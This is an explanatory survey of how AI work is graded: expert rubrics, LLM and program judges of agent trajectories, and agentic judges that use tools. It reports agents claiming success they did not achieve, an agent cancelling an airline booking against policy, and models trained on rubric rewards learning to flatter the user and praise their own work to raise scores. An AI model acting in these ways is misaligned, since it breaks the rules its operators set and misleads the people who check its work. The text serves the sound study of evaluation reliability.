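GDPval's public tasks now also have expert-written rubrics, and some developers report rubric scores instead of win rates. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports rubric scores for 201 of the 220 tasks. A rubric score measures how many of the rubric's requirements a model met, weighted by importance, but not whether an expert would prefer the model's work to a professional's.

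Rubrics and experts may also weigh appearance differently. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, graded Gemini 4 Carbon with the GDPval rubrics. It scored 88.1% when it could view images, including images of its own finished pages, and 88.2% when it couldn't. Singh and colleagues concluded that the tasks' essential information was available as text. In the original study, experts rejected GPT-5's work mainly because of formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, including by viewing the finished pages, raised its win rate by five points. Another possible explanation for Gemini's similar scores is that the rubrics give little weight to the formatting problems experts noticed, although the two experiments used different models.

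### Newer tests of rubric judges

MKA, from Google DeepMind, has 200 tasks based on blueprints, medical scans, maps and other visual material. Professionals wrote 14,284 criteria, about 71 per task. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, can open the finished files and run code to inspect them. It doesn't have to solve the task, because each criterion states the expected value or feature.

Three experts independently graded one model's work on each of 50 tasks. The judge agreed with them on 96.2% of criteria (kappa 0.91), and they agreed with each other on 99.8% (kappa nearly 1). The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most of them passed. Singh and colleagues mostly tested important criteria, so the judge's accuracy may differ on minor ones.

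Experts agreed far more often in MKA than in GDPval because checking a criterion, such as whether a spreadsheet contains a particular total, is easier than judging which of two spreadsheets is better. The rubric's writers had already decided which totals mattered and how much. Near-perfect agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but other experts might have chosen different ones.

Model judges fall further behind people when criteria leave more room for judgment. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had judges assess each step of an agent's work. The judge with the best average had a macro-F1 of 94.3 out of 100 at recognising completed subgoals, compared with 97.6 for a person. The same judge scored 61.9 at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible, while a person scored 91.6.

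The standard for an acceptable judge also varies. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians and an LLM judge marked 159 answers. The judge counted as acceptable if its macro-F1 was at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with less data, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

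### Criteria drift

Writing a rubric in advance assumes that people know what they want before they see any answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool that helped developers write criteria and grade a sample of outputs, then watched nine practitioners use it.

The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. They added new ones when they saw unexpected mistakes, and reinterpreted old ones as they learned what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. For example, a physician might start with the criterion "tells the patient to see a doctor", then read 20 replies that all meet it and realise that the useful ones also say how soon.

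A judge can apply the original criterion correctly to all 20 replies and still miss the difference the physician now cares about. Comparing the judge's marks with human marks on that criterion won't reveal the problem, because the human graders have to follow the same wording.

Drift also makes it harder to compare systems. A developer who changes the rubric has to regrade any systems graded with the old version. Since the criteria depend partly on the answers people have read, a rubric revised using one model's mistakes may overlook another's. Developers can reduce these problems by having experts grade a varied sample of outputs before the rubric is finalized, then checking periodically whether experts still prefer the high-scoring answers.

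Some choices in writing a rubric will remain arbitrary. Starace and colleagues acknowledged that other rubrics for the same papers would have been equally valid, even though each paper's author had helped write its rubric.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers had already trained assistants on judges' general preferences. In 2025 they began training them with a separate rubric for each prompt. The training works as in RLHF, except that the reward is a judge's total score on the rubric instead of a reward model's score. Rubrics allowed automatic rewards in fields such as medicine, where a program can't check most answers.

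Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models to write the rubrics. In the first version of their paper, the best method scored up to 28% higher than training on a judge's single overall rating, on a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) used checklists drawn from users' instructions. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks they tried, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose by three points.

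The cost of expert rubrics has led researchers to look for cheaper ones:

- *Health-SCORE* (2026) condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones that can apply to many prompts.
- *ClinAlign* (2026) prepared three rubrics for each of 7,034 medical questions: a model's draft, a version revised by physicians, and one that a model derived from general principles.
- *CLR-voyance* (2026) gave a model a hospital patient's full history, including what happened later, and had it write criteria for decisions made earlier. The criteria could not mention the later events.

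Using a judge for rubric-based training can make it less useful for evaluation. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to provide rewards for training on 2,000 HealthBench conversations and reports HealthBench scores on another 2,500. The separate test set prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the training criteria. But GPT-4.1 is also HealthBench's standard judge, so a model that learns to exploit its grading errors during training can also exploit them on the test.

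MKA's error rates show how this could happen. Suppose a model truly meets half of the criteria. A judge that wrongly passes 7.1% of the unmet criteria and wrongly fails 2.1% of the met ones will give it a score of about 52%. If training teaches the model to write answers for which the judge wrongly passes 30% of the unmet criteria, its score will rise to 64% without any real improvement. The judge's original test would not have detected this, because its answers came from models that had not trained against the judge.

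Huang and colleagues (2025) saw a simple version of the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Their models learned to begin answers by praising the user's question and to praise their own work. The researchers added another rubric to penalise such tricks, but they could only write it after noticing the tricks.

A higher score from the judge used in training is therefore weak evidence of better work. A different judge is a better check, though it may share some of the first one's errors. The strongest check is for experts to compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. GDPval's experts compared work by models and professionals in this way.

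## Judges that read agent trajectories, 2024 to 2026

GDPval and most rubric-based tests grade finished work, such as a memo or a spreadsheet. When an agent acts for someone, the result may be a change to a database or a web page. The agent's final message is only its account of what it did. To find out what happened, an evaluator has to inspect the database or page, or read the agent's trajectory, which can run to hundreds of steps.

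*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow this, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway and ends the conversation politely. A program check fails the run because the final database differs from the expected one, but an LLM judge that reads the conversation and the tool calls passes it.

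In one run, the trajectory showed a cancellation, but the judge had no copy of the policy that forbade it. In other runs, the trajectory leaves out a fact the judge needs, such as what a web page showed after the agent's last click. An agent can also take a forbidden step and still leave the database in the correct state, so a check of the final state can't detect the violation.

### Errors in program checks

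A program check takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same run. But someone has to write the expected result for every task, and the check tests only for that result.

Some checks are so strict that they reject correct answers. WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, includes a task to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentRewardBench* that the check for this task accepts only the park's name, so it rejects a full sentence naming Acadia National Park.

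Other checks are too lenient. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules while an agent works, describes a run on tau2-bench, the set of customer-service tasks that Im also used. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already taken any of the flights. The program check gave full marks because the task called for a cancellation, but *Soteria* counts both the upgrade and the failure to check for flights already taken as violations. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who found that on the same airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the agents' database changes broke the policy even when the final database was correct.

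The expected result may also be open to dispute. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the policy allowed more than one reasonable answer in seven of the 50 airline tasks. A later release of the benchmark changed 29 of the 50, including all seven. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same policy clause, but the expected answer permits a workaround in one and forbids it in the other. A program check will apply both answers without error, so nobody can tell from its scores that the policy is unclear.

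### Program checks and judges against expert labels

Lù and colleagues compared both program checks and LLM judges against the same expert labels. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, using five sets of web tasks. Six researchers who study web agents labelled whether each run had succeeded. When a second expert relabelled one batch, the two labels for success matched in 89.3% of cases.

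The study tested 12 judges. In the table, precision is the share of runs the evaluator passed that experts also passed, and recall is the share of runs experts passed that the evaluator also passed. The last column is recall divided by precision.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Successes reported for every 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
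| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judging method | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

Program checks missed many real successes and so under-reported success by about a third, while the judges over-reported it. No judge reached 70% precision overall, but results varied with the task. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on basic office-software tasks and 63.0% on tasks that depended on images.

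These errors would matter less if they affected every agent equally, but they didn't. The table gives success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Program check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Experts put GPT-4o nine percentage points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the program check both put Qwen2.5-VL slightly ahead. The percentages imply about 78 runs per agent, so Qwen2.5-VL's lead under each automatic method is only two or three runs. Even so, agreement between a judge and a program check is poor evidence that a ranking is right.

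Lù and colleagues also read runs that the GPT-4o judge had graded wrongly. The judge often accepted the agent's own reasoning. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In a third case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

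The judges were much worse at detecting unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying extra products. Experts had labelled these too. GPT-4o mini's precision in flagging runs with such actions was only about 7%, so roughly 13 of every 14 runs it flagged were false alarms.

### WebJudge and the choice of evidence

Fixed checks are especially hard to maintain on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and an LLM judge for it called WebJudge.

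A judge that sees only the final screenshot can miss whether the agent met an earlier requirement. One that sees every screenshot may run out of room in its prompt. WebJudge chooses among them:

1. A model reads the task and lists its requirements. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a set threshold.
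3. It reads the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, then decides whether the run succeeded.

WebJudge does not use the agent's reasoning or final reply. Xue and colleagues noticed that final replies often contained false claims, which made evaluation worse. The same kind of text misled the judges in AgentRewardBench.

At least two people labelled every run, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time, and the agent success rates it reported differed from those based on human labels by 3.8 percentage points on average. This gap is smaller than the roughly 15% disagreement rate because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. If a judge wrongly passes nine of 100 runs and wrongly fails six, it agrees with people on 85 runs but reports a success rate only three points too high.

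Developers had reported very optimistic success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark with easier tasks and a less reliable judge. On Online-Mind2Web, human labelers found that the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on only 61% of tasks.

A simple judging procedure can beat more elaborate ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six procedures with five models on 931 trajectories of agents using Android apps. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from the simplest procedure, with Gemini 3 Flash judging from the task, the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots. Adding screenshots could lower accuracy if their resolution had to be reduced. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 at much lower resolution.

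Two to four graduate students labelled each run and agreed in 88.4% of cases. The best judge's score of 90.9% is not directly comparable, because the students discussed their disagreements before settling the final labels. It still suggests that a good judge can come close to a careful person at recognising whether a phone agent has finished its task.

The mobile study also found that a judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.90 with how accurately the judge ranked agents. Precision alone had a correlation of zero. Lù and colleagues had made precision their main measure because training on a wrongly passed run can teach an agent bad habits. A judge chosen to filter training data may therefore be a poor choice for a leaderboard.

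### The airline cancellation and 2,159 other runs

Success on a phone or web task is usually visible on the screen. In customer service, the evaluator also has to know what the agent was allowed to do. Im tested this on 90 tau2-bench tasks, 50 for an airline and 40 for a shop, with 24 runs per task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were the agents, and GPT-4.1 mini also played the customer.

The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the customer's background and the transcript, including tool calls, but not the policy or the expected result. It judged each run twice, and a run passed if either verdict was a pass. The two verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time, but the judge agreed with the program check on only 56.2% of runs. Im published the full counts for this comparison.

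| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program check passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Program check failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed 2,065 of the 2,160 runs, or about 96%. Passing every run would have matched the program check on 53.4% of them, less than three points below the judge's actual agreement rate. Corrected for chance, the judge's agreement with the check is close to zero (kappa of about 0.07).

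These counts do not show which evaluator was right, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the expected result. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. They settled every disagreement by discussion. Im then weighted the 120 runs to represent all 2,160.

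The program check matched the human labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly 82% of the time, while the judge matched them 58% of the time. The judge wrongly passed 40% of runs and wrongly failed 2%.

In 11 of the 120 runs, the annotators confirmed that the agent changed the database when it should not have, as in the airline cancellation. The judge passed all 11. Im had shortened long transcripts, so the judge might have missed important details, but it still passed 10 of the 11 when given the complete transcripts.

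Im then tried stronger judges, with and without the policy in the prompt. The table gives the results with complete transcripts. The 55 correct runs are those that the annotators approved on all three questions.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
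| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Program check | 0 | 9 |
| Im's simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. They had all the information needed to catch the airline cancellation, but did not use it. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected 73% of the correct runs. A company using it to screen real conversations would have to review many good ones.

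Some of those rejections may come from a difference in standards. The annotators counted a run as compliant if it ended in a compliant state, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them. A judge that applies the policy to every step would fail some runs that the annotators passed. The annotators also found compliance hard to judge. Even after they had agreed on this standard, the kappa between their independent labels was only 0.31. Always answering "compliant" would have matched the final labels more often than the program check, the main judge or the simple rule did.

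The simple rule in the last row checks whether the agent changed the database if and only if the task called for a change. It needs no model, yet none of the judges was significantly more accurate at deciding whether the agent had handled the task correctly. But the rule uses the benchmark's answer key, which the judges did not have, to determine whether the task called for a change. Its perfect score on the 11 forbidden changes was also largely guaranteed, because Im included only runs with an unexpected database change. The rule caught 24 of all 53 wrong decisions about database changes. In most of the cases it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

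A company could still use such a rule if it specified in advance which kinds of request should lead to a change. This works poorly for cancellations, because only some reservations qualify. Someone would have to decide whether each one does, which is the judgment the company wanted to automate.

The study's only author was one of its two annotators, and the other annotator worked at the same company. All the models came from OpenAI. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If they were a random sample, six misses in 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%. The bias towards passing is better supported because it also appears in the comparison of all 2,160 runs.

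### Why repeatability is not validity

Im's judge tends to make the same mistake twice, because both of its verdicts come from the same model reading the same polite conversation. In measurement theory, such a judge is reliable, meaning that its repeated measurements agree, but not valid, because it does not measure what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high has the same problem.

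Its 98.2% consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because any judge that passes nearly every run will look consistent. A program that passed 95% of runs at random would repeat its own verdict about 90% of the time, since both verdicts would usually be passes.

Running a judge several times reduces only random errors. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared a single verdict with a majority vote of three verdicts on deliberately altered agent runs. The vote cost more but was no better at finding faults.

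### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

Mohammadi used a simulated support desk where the correct steps are known, so the test needed no human labels. A script first completed each task correctly, then Mohammadi changed one step and replayed the run. In one version, the agent refunded the right amount without checking whether the customer was eligible. The final reply was the same as in the correct run, so a judge that read only the request and the reply could not tell the two runs apart.

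The test contained 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply had not changed. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault. Reported as recall, the share of faults that a judge flags, this could pass for real skill. Mohammadi therefore subtracted the judge's flag rate on the original clean runs:

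paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

If a judge flags 30 of 50 refunds issued without an eligibility check, and also flags the 30 clean runs they came from, its recall is 60% but its paired discrimination is zero. This happened in the experiment, where the judge flagged some kinds of request whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole trajectory and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. This result depended partly on the instruction, because the model's paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

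Checking each step did not ensure that the judge also checked the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The step-by-step judge always caught one of these promises, but it caught any of the other three in only one of 42 runs. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also wrongly flagged every clean one.

These faults were simpler than many that real agents make, and each faulty run had only one. The judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one real run in 20 were faulty, nearly half of the judge's alarms would be false.

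### Tool calls without a reference answer

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested whether judges could assess a planned series of tool calls. The benchmark has 3,808 generated business tasks with known solutions, and each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The hard versions are vaguer but have the same solution. Five models proposed tool calls, and a program scored each plan on whether it used the right tools and arguments, put the calls in the right order and covered the whole request.

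Six LLM judges then scored the same four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1. Verma and colleagues measured alignment, which for each quality is

1 − |program's score − judge's score|

The paper reports that all six judges converged on an alignment of 77% to 82% on hard requests without the known solution. The full results range from 69% to 85%, depending on which model wrote the plans. But for any one model's plans, the best and worst judges were never much more than four percentage points apart.

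A judge can have high alignment without being accurate. If the program gives a plan scores of 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, a judge that gives full marks on everything has an alignment of 80%, the same as the plan's average score. The prompt told judges to start from full marks when they had no solution to compare with, so their similar results may partly reflect how good the plans were. Telling them to start from half marks raised average alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planners, but by no more than one point for the other three. Verma and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of the tasks was the main limit for capable planners.

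Showing judges the known solution did not always help. Across all the tests, it lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because these judges marked down plans whose steps were in a different but equally workable order. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's alignment was the same whether it saw the known solution or one from an unrelated task. Step-by-step reasoning, tested on one judge, changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

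The program was also an imperfect standard. One person checked 120 hard cases and agreed with 92.7% of its scores overall, but with only 82.5% of its scores for arguments. The program penalised optional extra arguments that the person considered harmless.

### Judging progress through a long task

Program checks of the final result also give no credit for partial progress. In *OSWorld-Pro*, computer tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. An agent that fails at the ninth subgoal has produced no final file, so it scores zero, the same as an agent that fails at the first. An LLM judge can record how far each agent got.

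GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge that nearly matched people at recognising completed subgoals, graded one trajectory for each of the 305 tasks for about $250, whereas the human labels took more than 5,000 hours. Assessing each step also revealed behaviour that a check at the end would miss. Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 steps unrelated to any subgoal, even in runs where it completed them all.

The judge was weaker at deciding whether a step had made progress, with a macro-F1 of 74.7 compared with 94.1 for a person. It trailed people most at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, and more reasoning made this worse. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 67.5 on feasibility and called the subgoal impossible in 9.7% of cases. With the most reasoning, its macro-F1 fell to 61.9 and it called the subgoal impossible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people.

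Some of these cases are hard to settle from screenshots. For example, a menu option may be in a submenu that the agent never opened, so the trajectory doesn't show whether the option exists. An agentic judge could open the submenu to check.

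## Judges that act: agents evaluating agents, 2024 to 2026

An agentic judge gathers evidence itself before giving a verdict, for example by opening files, running code or searching the web. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024) introduced the approach under that name and tested it on agents that write software. Its judge agreed with a panel of experts on about 90% of verdicts, compared with 70% for a plain LLM judge.

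### DevAI and its human graders

The test used DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to write a program that recognises emotions in speech. Its seven requirements include loading the recordings, building the model, saving its accuracy and plotting its errors. Many requirements depend on earlier ones. For instance, plotting the errors requires a working model.

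Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. All of them ran on GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task.

Three of the paper's authors then graded the results. They first worked alone for a total of 58 hours, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. Some of the disagreement arose because one grader accepted code only if it ran, while another judged it only by reading it. They then spent another 28.5 person-hours arguing over their differences until they reached a consensus.

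By that consensus, MetaGPT met 22% of the requirements, GPT-Pilot 45% and OpenHands 43%. If a requirement counts only when everything it depends on is also met, the figures fall to 6.55%, 28.96% and 28.68%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one whole task, and MetaGPT completed none.

### How the judge worked

Suppose the requirement is that a program saves images at 1080p resolution in a folder called "results". The judge checks it in five steps, each handled by its own module:

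1. *Graph* maps the project's files and the connections between them.
2. *Locate* picks the files that bear on the requirement, here the script and the saved images.
3. *Read* opens those files. It can handle 33 formats, including images and video.
4. *Retrieve* searches the coding agent's trajectory for recent steps that involved the files, and for any error messages.
5. *Ask* gives this evidence to a language model, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short reason.

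The judge has an advantage over a plain LLM judge because it finds the relevant files and leaves out the rest, but it doesn't run the code.

Zhuge and colleagues added modules to their judge one at a time and measured its agreement with the experts on OpenHands's work. Agreement rose from 65.0% with *ask* alone to 76.0% after adding *graph*, 82.2% after adding *read* and 90.4% after adding *locate*. Adding *retrieve* made no difference there but helped on GPT-Pilot's work.

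The researchers also built modules for searching code, planning the next check and remembering earlier verdicts, but removed all three because agreement fell to between 86% and 89%. They suspected that one wrong verdict in memory led to others. Some of these declines amount to only six or eight verdicts out of 365, so they may be due to chance. The researchers also chose the modules using the same human labels they later used to report the judge's accuracy on OpenHands, so that accuracy is probably slightly overstated.

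### Testing the 90% figure

Most requirements were not met, so a judge could often agree with the experts just by mostly answering "not met". The table compares the two judges, both of which had access to the trajectories, with a rule that always answers "not met". That rule's figures follow from the experts' consensus.

| Evaluator | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic judge | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
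| Plain LLM judge | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| One expert working alone, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Always "not met" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

On MetaGPT's work, the rule beats the plain LLM judge by nine points without reading anything.

If dependencies counted, the rule would agree with the experts even more often, on about 93% of MetaGPT's requirements and 71% of the other two agents'. But the published agreement rates can't come from labels that count dependencies. With dependencies counted, the experts marked 28.7% of OpenHands's requirements as met, and the plain judge without the trajectories marked 2.2%. Even if they never marked the same requirement as met, they would have disagreed on at most 30.9% and agreed on at least 69.1%. The published agreement rate is only 60.4%. The figures in the table are therefore the fair comparison.

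The agentic judge is still well ahead of the plain one after correcting for chance agreement. The published pass rates and agreement rates imply a kappa of 0.73 to 0.80 for the agentic judge and 0.18 to 0.42 for the plain one.

Zhuge and colleagues warned that agreement rates can mislead when few requirements are met. They added precision-recall curves, on which a rule that never answers "met" gets no credit because its recall is zero. By this measure, the agentic judge evaluated OpenHands's work better than any single expert did.

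Averaged over the three coding agents, the judge agreed with the experts' consensus 89.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a typical expert and 91.2% for the best one. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because each of them helped form the consensus. But it rests on one set of small projects and three experts who were also authors of the paper.

The agentic judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours, while the experts needed 86.5 hours, or about $1,300 at an assumed $15 an hour. The judge therefore saved nearly 98% of both the time and the money. However, the human total covers three experts and their long debate, and the saving is about 90% compared with one expert working alone. The plain LLM judge cost almost the same ($29.63) and finished in 11 minutes, so the savings come from using an LLM judge, whether or not it is agentic.

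### A formal definition

Researchers soon applied the word "agentic" to many kinds of judge, including groups of models that only vote. In the first version of their survey, from January 2026, You and colleagues sorted these judges into three stages by how freely they could adapt. In a later version, You and colleagues defined them by what they check. They start from an ordinary LLM judge, which they write as

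verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the work to be judged and C is everything else in the prompt, such as the rubric or a reference answer. The judge can use only x, C and what it learned in training.

An agentic judge works in a loop. At each step *t* it has a state s_t, which holds the work and everything it has found so far:

- It chooses an action a_t based on the state.
- The action returns an observation o_t.
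- The judge updates its state: s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t).
- When it stops, at step T, it derives the verdict from the final state: verdict = g(s_T).

Suppose a customer-service agent claims to have paid a refund. The judge's first state contains the customer's request and the agent's reply. Its first action is to look up the payment in the database, and the observation is that no payment exists. The updated state includes this observation, which contradicts the agent's reply. The judge can then fail the run or check further, for instance whether the payment went to another account.

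An ordinary judge could reach the same verdict if its prompt included the database record. The loop matters when nobody knows in advance which record the judge will need.

To count as agentic, a judge must take at least one action that obtains evidence, verifies something specific, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check. Three models that score the same answer and vote do not qualify, even if their prompts assign them different roles, such as lawyer, doctor and teacher. The DevAI judge qualifies because it runs a fixed sequence of checks, even though it never plans its own steps.

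### Tools, plans, memory and cooperation

You and colleagues describe four mechanisms that supply these checks. A judge can combine several of them.

Tools can give a judge information that isn't in its prompt. Running code and searching were the most common uses of tools among 34 judges that the survey examined in detail. A judge called VerifiAgent first checks whether a solution is complete and consistent, then picks a tool to suit the problem, such as a Python interpreter for a calculation or a search engine for a factual claim.

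Running software also shows whether it works, which the DevAI judge could only infer. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that runs the software built for 50 Python projects. One project chooses sites for warehouses in a Chinese province. The judge tests whether the calculated site has plausible coordinates, then runs the program and checks that its map shows the shops in blue and the site in red. The researchers found general-purpose models unstable in this role and trained a 30-billion-parameter model for it. They report over 90% agreement with people when the software's interface was fixed in advance.

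An agent judge can plan what to check and in what order. Evaluation Agent, which tests image and video generators, examines one aspect of a generator's output, uses the result to choose the next, and stops when it has enough evidence. A judge with a fixed checklist would put the same effort into every system.

Memory lets a judge keep findings for later use. Most judges keep findings only from the current case, but FACT-AUDIT, which tests how well models check facts, also collects the cases that a model handled badly and uses them to choose what to test next.

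Cooperative evaluation divides the work between several models. In CollabEval, the models first judge an answer separately, then discuss it, and a final judge resolves any remaining disagreement. The discussion ends early if the models agree or their verdicts stop changing. You et al. caution that neither agreement nor stability shows how likely the verdict is to be right.

### AJ-Bench: the same judge with and without tools

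*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge gains from access to the environment. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For files, databases and office software, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to recreate the final state of the computer. The judge could then open the finished spreadsheet or query the database. For web research, the judge could visit the pages the agent had cited.

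One task was to name three films that each opened on the same day in China and the United States in 2024. An agent listed *The Beekeeper*. The judge opened the pages the agent had cited, found a release date of 12 January 2024 for both countries, and accepted the answer.

Two models judged the whole benchmark with and without tools. With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. These averages give equal weight to seven groups of tasks, including the small office groups, where GPT-5 mini gained most. If the groups were weighted by their number of trajectories, GPT-5 mini's gain would be about 9.5 points instead of 13.4, while DeepSeek-V3.2's would increase slightly.

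Tools did not always make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek with tools beat every model without them, but Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools. In a smaller test of four other models, tools improved 11 of 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

The error rates reveal more about what the tools did. The table gives DeepSeek's results on some of the task groups.

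| Task group | Successes wrongly failed, without and with tools | Failures wrongly passed, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 54.0% → 20.6% | 11.1% → 11.1% |
| Spreadsheets | 28.1% → 21.1% | 33.3% → 19.3% |
| Files | 30.5% → 8.6% | 49.8% → 49.3% |
| Databases | 11.4% → 6.4% | 69.8% → 56.6% |
| Multi-step web research | 49.3% → 17.4% | 20.6% → 36.1% |

Tools mostly helped DeepSeek recognise good work. Without them, it marked more than half of the successful presentation runs as failures, probably because it couldn't see the finished slides. It was much worse at catching failures. Even with tools, it passed about half of the failed file runs and more than half of the failed database runs, and on multi-step web research it passed more faulty answers than it had without them. GPT-5 mini's improvement was more balanced. On spreadsheets, for instance, its rate of wrongly passing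 failures fell from 36.8% to 8.8%.

A developer who wants to filter out bad runs should therefore look at these rates as well as F1. A judge that passed every run would get an F1 of 66.7 on the office tasks, where half of the runs succeeded. GPT-5 mini without tools scored lower on all three office groups.

More reasoning did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek's scores did rise when it was allowed more interactions with the environment, and they rose most when its limit had been very low.

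### No clear advantage on fixed pairs of answers

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary judges that reason before they answer. They used RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where the judge always chooses between two fixed answers.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
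| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Think-RM | Ordinary | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RRM | Ordinary | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | Ordinary | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge, which can run code, led on two of the three tests. On RM-Bench, the other four agentic judges all did worse than the three ordinary ones, and on JudgeBench they were at least 12 points behind.

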